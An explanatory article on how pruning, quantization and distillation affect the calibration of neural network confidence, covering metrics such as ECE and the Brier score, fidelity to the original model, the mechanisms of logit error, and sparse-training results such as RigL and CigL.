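# Calibration and confidence of pruned, quantized and distilled models

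## What does it mean for a compressed model's confidence to be calibrated?

Model compression shrinks a trained neural network or reduces the computation it needs, so that it fits on a phone or runs on fewer server chips. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners, lists the three most common methods: pruning, which deletes weights (the network's learned numbers); quantization, which stores them with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Engineers mostly judge a compressed model by its accuracy, and accept it if it gets about as many test questions right as the original model (the uncompressed network at full precision).

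Most networks attach a probability to each answer, and other systems act on that number. Hospital software, for example, might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the probability falls below 0.9. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Compression can change the probabilities while leaving nearly all the answers the same, so an accuracy test cannot show whether the model is still calibrated.

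### From logits to confidence

A classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs into categories, computes a raw score called a logit for each category. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three categories and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model answers with the top category, and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.84. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding 5 to all three would change nothing. The gap between the top two, here 2, is the margin. (Some papers measure the margin between the two probabilities instead.)

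A language model likewise gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where tokens are words or pieces of words. On a multiple-choice question the answer can be a single letter, so researchers take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to one. When the options are phrases, the model assigns a probability to the full text of each option, and evaluators usually correct for length, because the probability of a longer phrase is the product of more numbers below one.

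Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended questions because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, address this by sampling many responses to a question and having another model reduce each one to a short answer. They define confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer.

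Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models across six question sets. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On one of the question sets, the chat models without special training in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such round values. Token probabilities can fail to reflect doubts a model raised while reasoning. If it reasons in writing and ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is then close to certain whatever doubts came earlier. A result about one kind of confidence therefore does not necessarily hold for the other, and researchers have to specify which kind a compression experiment measured.

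### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

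$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $B_m$ is the set that falls into bin $m$.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at just two levels of confidence. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95 and gets 51 of them right, an accuracy of 0.85. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.65 and gets 26 right, which is exactly 0.65. Then

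$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.65| = 0.06.$$

The model produces so few distinct confidence values that ECE can be computed without bins. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, defines ECE directly as a sum over the values a model produces. The model's average confidence is 0.83 and its accuracy is 0.77, so it is overconfident by 0.06. ECE alone would not show the direction of the error, because an underconfident model with gaps of the same size gets the same score.

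Suppose a model gets the same 77 questions right but reports a confidence of 0.77 every time. Its one group has confidence 0.77 and accuracy 0.77, so its ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Its confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation.

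| | Model with two levels (0.95 and 0.65) | Model that always reports 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average confidence | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.1735 | 0.1771 |
| Log loss | 0.555 | 0.539 |

The measures in the last two rows of the table don't need bins. The Brier score squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages over all predictions. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. In the table, both are applied only to whether the answer was right, but papers on classifiers often apply them to the full list of categories. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting its true probabilities. For that reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and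 colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score in its test of stated confidence.

Both scores also mix calibration with other things. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, sets out a decomposition of proper scores into reliability (the calibration part), minus resolution (how far the groups differ in accuracy), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. For the model with two levels the Brier score comes to 0.0060 − 0.0096 + 0.1771. Overconfidence costs it 0.0060, but sorting its answers into a better group and a worse one earns back 0.0096, and so it beats the model that always reports 0.77. Log loss reverses the verdict. It punishes confident mistakes severely, and the nine wrong answers given at 0.95 account for nearly half of the model's total. Two respectable measures can therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, which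 is a good reason to look for more than one number in a compression study. (Some studies also use prediction sets, lists of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate.)

Real models produce confidence on a continuous scale, so their ECE depends on the choice of bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that researchers usually take 10, 15 or 20 bins and have no agreed rule for placing them. Bins that are too wide hide errors. If 32 of the 40 answers at 0.65 in the example were right, the model would be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.12. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the ECE would be zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.83. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent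 error.

Bins that are too narrow add noise, which does not cancel because ECE takes absolute values. If a bin holds ten answers, each with confidence 0.85, the number of correct answers must be whole, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05. Lane points out that, for the same reason, measured ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration is unchanged. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), moving between 10 and 20 bins changed the ECE of the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by up to about 13% of its value.

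Adaptive calibration error partly addresses this by setting the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. This avoids nearly empty bins but makes some bins wide. Lane reports that estimates from equally filled bins are less biased than those from bins of equal width. In its original form, the measure also covers the probabilities of all the categories, while ordinary ECE uses only the highest one. ECE can still be used to compare an original model with its compressed copy, provided that both are tested on the same questions with the same bins. But a difference of 0.01 on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that their calibration differs.

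### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or cuts them out, and sparsity is the share removed. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the methods into unstructured pruning, which can remove any individual weight; structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, channels or layers; and semi-structured pruning, which typically removes a fixed number of weights from each small block, such as two in every four. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a method for language models, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the input it acts on and deletes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. Image classifiers are usually pruned iteratively, by removing some weights, retraining the network to recover accuracy, and repeating. Retraining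 very large language models is expensive, and many experiments omit it. Whether a network was retrained after pruning matters a great deal for interpreting its calibration results, because retraining can change its confidence as well as its accuracy.

Quantization replaces each weight, normally a 16-bit or 32-bit number, with a nearby value from a short list. In the symmetric version that *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) describes, the spacing of the list for $N$ bits is

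$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}-1}.$$

At 4 bits, if the largest weight is 0.70, the spacing between representable values is 0.10. A weight of 0.34 becomes the integer 3, which the network reads back as 0.30, and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model in this way. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest value. GPTQ works layer by layer to limit the error in each layer's output, while AWQ rescales the most important weights to reduce the harm from rounding. Quantization-aware training builds the rounding into training. *QaRL* (2026) explains that the network computes its answers with simulated rounding while a master copy of the weights stays at full precision, so that training can adapt to the error. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) says that post-training quantization is more sensitive to noise but is easier and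 needs fewer resources. Some schemes also quantize activations, the numbers that pass between layers. W4A16, for example, means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, not just its top answer. These are usually softened by dividing the logits by a number above 1 before the softmax, which shifts probability from the top answer to the others. Many recipes add an ordinary training loss on the true labels. A pruned or quantized network is an altered version of the original, but a student can have a different architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, because the teacher influences it only through the training signal. In a comparison, the teacher serves as the original model, though a fair test also includes a network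 of the student's size trained without a teacher. Engineers also combine methods, for instance by distilling a model and then quantizing the student, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the order matters.

The term "calibration data" can cause confusion. Many pruning and quantization methods run a few example inputs through the network to determine which weights matter or how to set the scales, and the literature calls these examples calibration data. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) defines the term as a small set of unlabeled examples used to generate layer activations. Without labels, the examples can't be used to check whether the model's answers are right, so calibration in this sense doesn't mean calibrated confidence. A paper on language models can refer to "calibrated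 methods" and mean only that the methods use such examples. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses the compression sense in a title that also mentions uncertainty. Calling the examples "compression data" would make the two meanings harder to confuse.

### Faithful to the original or true to the facts

A compressed model's confidence can be judged on both calibration and fidelity. Calibration means that the confidence matches how often the model is right, while fidelity means that both the confidence and the answers match those of the original model. Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers, but researchers can measure fidelity on any text because they need only the original model for comparison.

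Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, make the case for fidelity. They argue that compression is meant to produce a drop-in replacement, so evaluators should measure distance from the original model as well as capability. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy stayed within two percentage points. But in every scheme except an 8-bit version of GPTQ, many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them. Accuracy barely moved because these changes, which they call flips, roughly cancelled out.

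Distance between probabilities has its own measures. For an original distribution $p$ and a compressed one $q$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation are

$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|.$$

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared divergence with changes in the top token across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, but the conversion from KL to changed tokens varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio counts every change of top token, whereas Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so their flip rates are not interchangeable.

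Neither kind of fidelity measure uses the correct answers, so fidelity guarantees calibration only if the original model was calibrated. An exact copy of the earlier model with two levels of confidence has perfect fidelity, but it inherits that model's overconfidence and its ECE of 0.06. A less faithful copy that gives the same answers but reports 0.85 in place of 0.95 has an ECE of zero. If each question has two options, that copy's total variation from the original is 0.10 on the 60 questions where its confidence changed, and all of that difference improves calibration.

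A distilled model that differs from its teacher is not necessarily worse. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often predict quite differently from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them, and that when the two share an architecture, failing to match the teacher can help the student generalize better. Whether fidelity to the original model or calibration matters more depends on the use. A company that tuned its thresholds around the original model wants fidelity, while someone who takes a confidence of 0.9 to mean "right nine times in ten" needs calibration.

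### How well calibrated the originals are

The original model's calibration therefore matters, and it has varied between generations of models. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the large image networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.165 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, made more mistakes on the same images but had an ECE of 0.049. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The training loss partly explains this. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still lower the log loss by making the network more confident, even when its accuracy on new images doesn't justify that confidence.

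Their remedy was temperature scaling. Divide all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The logits 3, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.84; with $T = 2$ they give 0.63. The order of the logits stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. Minimizing log loss on held-out labeled examples gives $T$. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, though it cannot correct every kind of error.

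That overconfidence was found in particular older networks and doesn't hold for all newer ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. A compression method that slightly raises confidence would therefore make the 2017 ResNet's calibration worse but could improve ConvNeXt's, so a report that compression harms calibration and a report that it helps may both accurately describe the same shift in different models.

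A language model's calibration varies with its training stage. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that this often extends to the meaning of short open answers. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke that calibration. Calibration also hasn't improved steadily with each release. Among the 15 commercial models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score, 0.367, while Google's previous generation did better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875.

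Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Michael and colleagues had models predict a person's age at death and the probability that the prediction fell within a given range. For a range of one year either side, the models gave a probability of 34% when the true figure was 10%, and for twenty years either side they gave 81% when it was 92%. The same models were overconfident on the harder, narrow range and underconfident on the easier, wide one, so a compressed model's ECE means little without the original model's ECE on the same test.

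## Why would removing or rounding weights change a model's confidence?

A network computes its logits from its weights, so deleting or rounding weights changes the logits, and the softmax turns those changes into different probabilities. The effect on confidence depends on the pattern of the change. For answer $k$ on input $x$, the compressed logit can be written as

$$\hat{z}_k(x) = c\,z_k(x) + e_k(x)$$

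where $c$ is one factor shared by all answers and inputs, and $e_k(x)$ is whatever error is left over.

A factor $c$ below 1 brings all the logits closer together, which lowers confidence without changing any answer, just as a temperature above 1 does. The leftover error can widen the margin on one photograph and narrow it on another, and it can change answers. If it grows as large as the differences between the logits, the model can no longer tell answers apart, and rescaling the logits cannot fix this.

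Deleting layers can shrink the logits with little added error. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options. Deleting the top six of its 28 layers changed only 11 of 1,494 answers, but ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.392. The temperature that best corrected the model's confidence was 0.24, so the logits had become about four times too small. Rounding the same model's weights left $c$ close to 1 and mostly added error. The margin change left over after a straight-line fit had a standard deviation of 0.14 at 8 bits, 1.30 at 4 bits and 2.47 at 3 bits.

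Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, derive both effects from the geometry of a language model's last step. The model ends with a vector called the hidden state, and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with a stored vector for the token. Rounding the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits changed the hidden state's length by only 3.7% on average but turned it by about 12.5 degrees. If the rotation angle is $\alpha$ and the new length is $\rho$ times the old, a token's logit becomes

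$$\hat{z}_k = (\rho\cos\alpha)\,z_k + (\rho\,q_k\sin\alpha\,\tan\theta_k)\,z_k.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the token's vector and the original hidden state, and $q_k$ is a random number equally likely to be positive or negative. The first term scales every token's logit by the same factor. If the hidden state turned by 12.5 degrees with no change in length, this term would shrink every logit by about 2.4%. The other term differs from token to token. The derivation assumes that the hidden state turns in a random direction, which may not be true of real rounding.

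The errors stay this small partly because they cancel. Chen and colleagues found that the error each layer adds tends to oppose the error from earlier layers. A randomly initialized copy of the model, with weights rounded just as accurately, ended up with 5.5 times as much error in its hidden state.

Pruning also causes shrinkage because a channel's activations vary less from input to input when few of the weights feeding it remain, as *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) explains. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) shows that this loss of variation compounds from layer to layer. In an extreme case, a ResNet-20 pruned to 90% sparsity in one step could no longer distinguish between categories and put more than 99.4% of its inputs into a single one.

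### Confidence and accuracy can move separately

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\text{change in overconfidence} = \text{change in confidence} - \text{change in accuracy}.$$

Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 80%. If compression lowers its accuracy by 3 points and its average confidence by 1, to 77% and 79%, the model becomes overconfident by 2 points even though its confidence fell. A model can also become underconfident without any change in its accuracy.

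Removing layers can shift a model's logits enough to change its confidence in an answer without changing the answer. When Khan and Tiwari deleted Laya's top four layers, accuracy went from 87.3% to 87.5%, but average confidence fell from 92.3% to 82.3%. The model went from 5 points overconfident to about 5 points underconfident, yet its ECE hardly moved, from 0.058 to 0.061. Someone relying on a fixed confidence threshold would not have noticed the change from accuracy or ECE. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) also attributes the calibration damage it found after removing attention layers from Mistral and Llama models to small logit shifts. A Qwen model in the same experiments became better calibrated on sentiment tasks.

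### When the top two answers swap

Let $a$ be the original model's top answer, $b$ the runner-up and $m = z_a - z_b$ the margin between them. Leaving aside any common scaling, the runner-up overtakes the top answer when

$$e_b - e_a > m.$$

Only the difference between the errors matters. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the runner-up must gain more than 2 on the leader.

A stricter condition rules out a change altogether. The top answer is safe from every rival if

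$$m > |e_a| + \max_{k \neq a} |e_k|.$$

In the example, the top answer cannot change as long as every logit moves by less than 1. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this for classifiers shown altered images, but the proof only compares two sets of logits, so it also applies to compression. Felicio proves a version for probabilities, in which the top answer cannot change while the total variation is below half the gap between the top two probabilities, or about 0.36 in the example. These are worst-case guarantees, and many answers with smaller margins also stay the same because the errors often move both logits in the same direction or widen the gap between them.

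### A two-answer illustration

A hypothetical model that chooses between two answers illustrates how random error affects calibration. Its confidence at margin $m$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and it is perfectly calibrated before compression. Compression adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the margin, regardless of which answer is right. The averages in the table are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on a real network.

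| Original margin | Original confidence and accuracy | Chance of a swap | Compressed confidence | Compressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 16% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When the original model rates two answers as equally likely, a compression error in either direction makes the compressed model favor one of them. Its confidence in that answer averages 0.67, although its choice is still no more accurate than chance.

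At a margin of 3, the answers almost never swap, so accuracy falls by only about 0.001. Confidence falls more because the softmax curve flattens as confidence approaches 1. An error of −1 lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.88, while an error of +1 raises it only to 0.98.

In the row for a margin of 1, average confidence stays almost the same, but accuracy drops by 7 points because about one answer in six changes. The same random error therefore makes this model overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on easy ones, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

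### How real compression error differs

Some measurements fit the illustration well. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested 4-bit weights and activations in LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many tokens at once. Where the original margin was below 0.1, 47% of LLaDA's tokens and 51% of Dream's changed, close to the 50% expected from random error. *ReSET* (2026) found that quantization spread out the probabilities of tokens the original model was sure of and sharpened some of the most uncertain ones, as in the top and bottom rows of the table.

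The assumption of zero average error is less secure. Felicio found that where the gap between the original top two tokens was small, compression narrowed it about as often as it widened it. In Laya, 4-bit rounding lowered margins by about 0.4. Part of this disagreement may come from how the margin is defined. Khan and Tiwari compared the original top answer with the highest-scoring alternative after compression. When there are several alternatives, the one whose score the errors raised most tends to rank highest, so even purely random error would lower the measured margin on average. A model with only two answers cannot show this effect.

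Random error doesn't fully explain the change in confidence, though. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that a 3-bit Qwen3-4B sampled at temperature 0.6 had probabilities as spread out as the original's at 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's logits did not have this effect, so the quantization error must have been partly systematic. Most of the extra spread came from tokens where the model was already unsure, which differs from the illustration's result at a tie. *HiFA4* (2026) found that a direct 4-bit version of attention narrowed margins even on questions that the original and compressed models all answered correctly.

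The bell curve is also only approximate. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score responses so that another system can pick the better one. Under the illustration's assumptions, an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes a swap with probability $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula predicted too many swaps in all 30 combinations of model and quantizer. For one chat model acting as a judge, it predicted too few (23.6%, against an actual 37.6%), because even comparisons three to five standard deviations from a tie were changing.

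Errors may also depend on the input. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the original model's uncertainty about a token and the KL divergence after quantization. This could be because logit errors are larger on uncertain tokens, but some correlation would appear even if the errors were the same size everywhere. In the two-answer model, a small logit error moves the probability more than five times as far at a tie as at a margin of 3.

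### Why accuracy can look robust

*An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) explains why image classifiers lose so little accuracy when their weights are rounded. Low-confidence answers change most easily because their margins are small, but they were often wrong anyway, so changing them loses little accuracy. In a calibrated two-answer model, changing an answer of confidence $p$ lowers its chance of being right from $p$ to $1-p$, a drop of $2p-1$. The drop is 0.10 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95. With many categories, a wrong answer can also change into another wrong answer, which leaves accuracy the same.

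Researchers tested ResNet-56 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. They quantized the trained networks without retraining, keeping activations at 8 bits while lowering the weights from 8 bits to 4. At each step they measured how many predictions changed, how confident the original network had been in each, and how much the error rate rose. With mild rounding, mostly low-confidence predictions changed, and the rise in the error rate was only a small fraction of the share of predictions that changed. As precision fell further, confident predictions began to change too, and accuracy fell more per changed prediction.

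Later experiments measured the same pattern in other kinds of model. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya in several ways and found that, on average, 1.73% of its right answers changed, compared with 11.46% of its wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that language models' wrong answers changed at least twice as often as their right ones. Shewale and colleagues found that quantizing a 1-billion-parameter reward model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions. Sixty changed for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

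Xia and colleagues concluded that overconfidence may protect accuracy under quantization. An overconfident network's correct answers have large margins, so rounding rarely changes them. Its low-confidence answers are even less accurate than their confidence suggests, so it loses little accuracy when they change. A better-calibrated network might therefore lose more accuracy when quantized, and designers would have to trade calibration against accuracy after quantization. Their evidence is that once predictions with confidence above about 0.5 began to change, the accuracy lost per change rose faster for ResNet-50 than for ResNet-56, which was much more overconfident.

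That evidence is suggestive but weak, because the two networks differ in architecture, dataset and amount of rounding error, and the experiment did not vary calibration while holding the rest fixed. Higher confidence also helps preserve answers only if the margins grow relative to the errors. Doubling all the weights in a network's last layer doubles its logits and raises its confidence, but it also doubles that layer's rounding errors, so rounding changes the same answers. Similarly, temperature scaling after training does not change the order of the logits, so the dilemma does not apply to it, and Xia and colleagues exempt it. They thought the dilemma might affect methods applied during training, such as label smoothing (training toward targets slightly short of certainty), and left this for future testing.

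Results from reward models support the view that the error's size relative to the margins matters. Within one model family, Shewale and colleagues found that the error's standard deviation was 0.34 times the spread of the margins in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 0.10 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. Far fewer of the larger model's decisions changed.

### Retraining can raise confidence by itself

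Engineers usually retrain an image classifier after pruning it, and retraining changes the logits again. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the same as log loss. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the top category is correct, the loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted category unchanged, raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and reduces the loss to 0.02.

The training loss never reaches its minimum, as *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out, so training keeps rewarding larger logits even on examples already classified correctly. This incentive helped make the large image networks of 2017 overconfident. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) tracked the overall size of the logits and found that it grew during training, even on images unlike the training data.

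Larger logits raise the loss on training examples that the network misclassifies, so how strongly training favors larger logits in a pruned network should depend on how well the network can still fit its training data. At moderate sparsity, retraining may restore nearly perfect accuracy on the training images, and confidence can then keep rising without a matching gain in accuracy on new images. If pruning removes so many weights that the network misclassifies much of the training set, larger logits do less to reduce the loss. Weight decay also limits logit growth, and the softened targets used in distillation reduce the benefit of near-certain predictions.

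Comparing an original network with one that was pruned and then retrained mixes the effect of removing weights with the effect of extra training. Giving the unpruned network the same extra training would help separate the two effects.

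## Does pruning make models overconfident?

Pruning makes some models overconfident and others underconfident, depending largely on whether their confidence falls as fast as their accuracy. Experiments on image classifiers between 2020 and 2024 gave contradictory answers, partly because the researchers trained their sparse networks in very different ways. Some networks were sparse from the first step of training, while others started out dense and were pruned and retrained, in one round or many. A 2026 experiment on language models removed whole layers without any retraining.

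### Networks that are sparse from the start

The main evidence for overconfidence comes from sparse training, in which a network lacks most of its connections throughout training, saving memory both then and afterwards. A mask of ones and zeros determines which weights are active. RigL, a widely used method, updates the mask at regular intervals, replacing the smallest-magnitude active weights with the inactive weights to which the training loss is most sensitive.

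In *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 at sparsities from 0 to 99.9%. Up to 95% sparsity, accuracy stayed close to the full network's, but ECE rose and the networks became more overconfident. Past 95%, accuracy dropped steeply, to 41.7% at 99.7% sparsity and 23.5% at 99.9%. ECE fell over part of this range and then rose again.

The first row of the table shows a similar rise and fall in networks trained with SET, an older method that adds new connections at random. The other rows give the ECE of RigL networks on CIFAR-10.

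| Network, dataset and method | 0% sparsity | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, SET | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.087 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, RigL | – | – | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| Wide-ResNet-22-2, CIFAR-10, RigL | – | – | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

In the two RigL rows, ECE rose by about a third in ResNet-50 but halved in Wide-ResNet-22-2, so higher sparsity does not worsen calibration in every network.

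Changes in accuracy help explain the difference. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, going from 80% to 99% sparsity lowered ResNet-50's average confidence by 1.2 percentage points and its accuracy by 2.7. Wide-ResNet-22-2 lost 11.0 points of average confidence and 9.3 points of accuracy.

Wide-ResNet-22-2 is much smaller than ResNet-50, so it has far fewer weights left at 99% sparsity. It probably can no longer fit its training images well, so training does less to increase its logits. The same effect could explain why ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 drops past 95% sparsity.

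Lei and colleagues explain that drop in a similar way, by comparing the very sparse network to a shallow one that learns only some of the patterns in the data. They attribute the rise before 95% to missing connections, which block some of the paths training could take toward better weights, so the network ends up with worse ones. They present this account mostly as an analogy and leave detailed measurements to future work.

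### Two masks and an average

Lei and colleagues also propose a remedy called CigL, which keeps RigL's mask and adds a second one. At every training step, the second mask switches off a random share of the remaining weights, for instance 10%, which makes training explore more combinations of weights. Near the end of training, the first mask stops changing. After each further pass through the data, the program multiplies the current weights $W^{(s)}$ by both masks, $M$ and $Z^{(s)}$, and adds the result to a running average. The finished network uses the average of all $S$ copies:

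$$W_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} M \odot Z^{(s)} \odot W^{(s)}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The result is a single network, so it costs about as much to run as the RigL version.

On CIFAR-10, CigL lowered the ECE of both networks at all four sparsities from 80% to 99%. The largest reduction was for ResNet-50 at 99% sparsity, where ECE fell by 47.8%, from 0.0571 to 0.0298, and accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.4%. If the network stayed overconfident, about two-fifths of that reduction came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. CigL also reduced ECE on ImageNet at 80% and 90% sparsity, with similar accuracy.

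Lei and colleagues justify the method in Bayesian terms. A finite training set leaves many settings of the weights plausible, and a Bayesian prediction averages over them according to how plausible each one is:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \text{data})\,dw$$

Averaging the predictions of plausible networks lowers confidence on inputs where they disagree. Suppose two equally plausible networks choose between answers A and B. One scores A 4 points above B, and the other scores A 1 point below B. They give A probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63.

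Lei and colleagues prove that CigL's training objective has the same form as the objective for approximating a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The proof uses several approximations, such as estimating an integral from a single sample. More importantly, it covers training but not the final prediction. CigL averages the weights and then makes one prediction, whereas the Bayesian formula averages the predictions. In the example, if scores depended linearly on the weights, averaging the weights would put A 1.5 points ahead, with a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.63. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they keep only the mean of the distribution over weights, but argue that users of sparse training want a single small network and that calibration improved anyway.

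The CigL experiments give the Bayesian explanation little support. One version averaged the predictions of several sampled networks, which is closer to the Bayesian formula, but its ECE was higher than CigL's at 95% and 99% sparsity. Those averaged predictions may have been underconfident, because switching off even a few more weights badly damages a very sparse network. Monte Carlo dropout, an established method that averages predictions over random masks, also gave inconsistent results. Combined with RigL, it had a lower ECE than CigL in five of the eight combinations of network and sparsity, but for Wide-ResNet-22-2 at 99% sparsity its ECE was 0.150, compared with 0.010 for CigL.

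The two parts of CigL, random masks and averaging, seem to improve calibration only when used together. Random masks alone raised ECE in five of eight combinations, and averaging alone also raised it in five of eight. CigL did improve calibration in these tests, but the Bayesian proof doesn't explain why it needs both parts.

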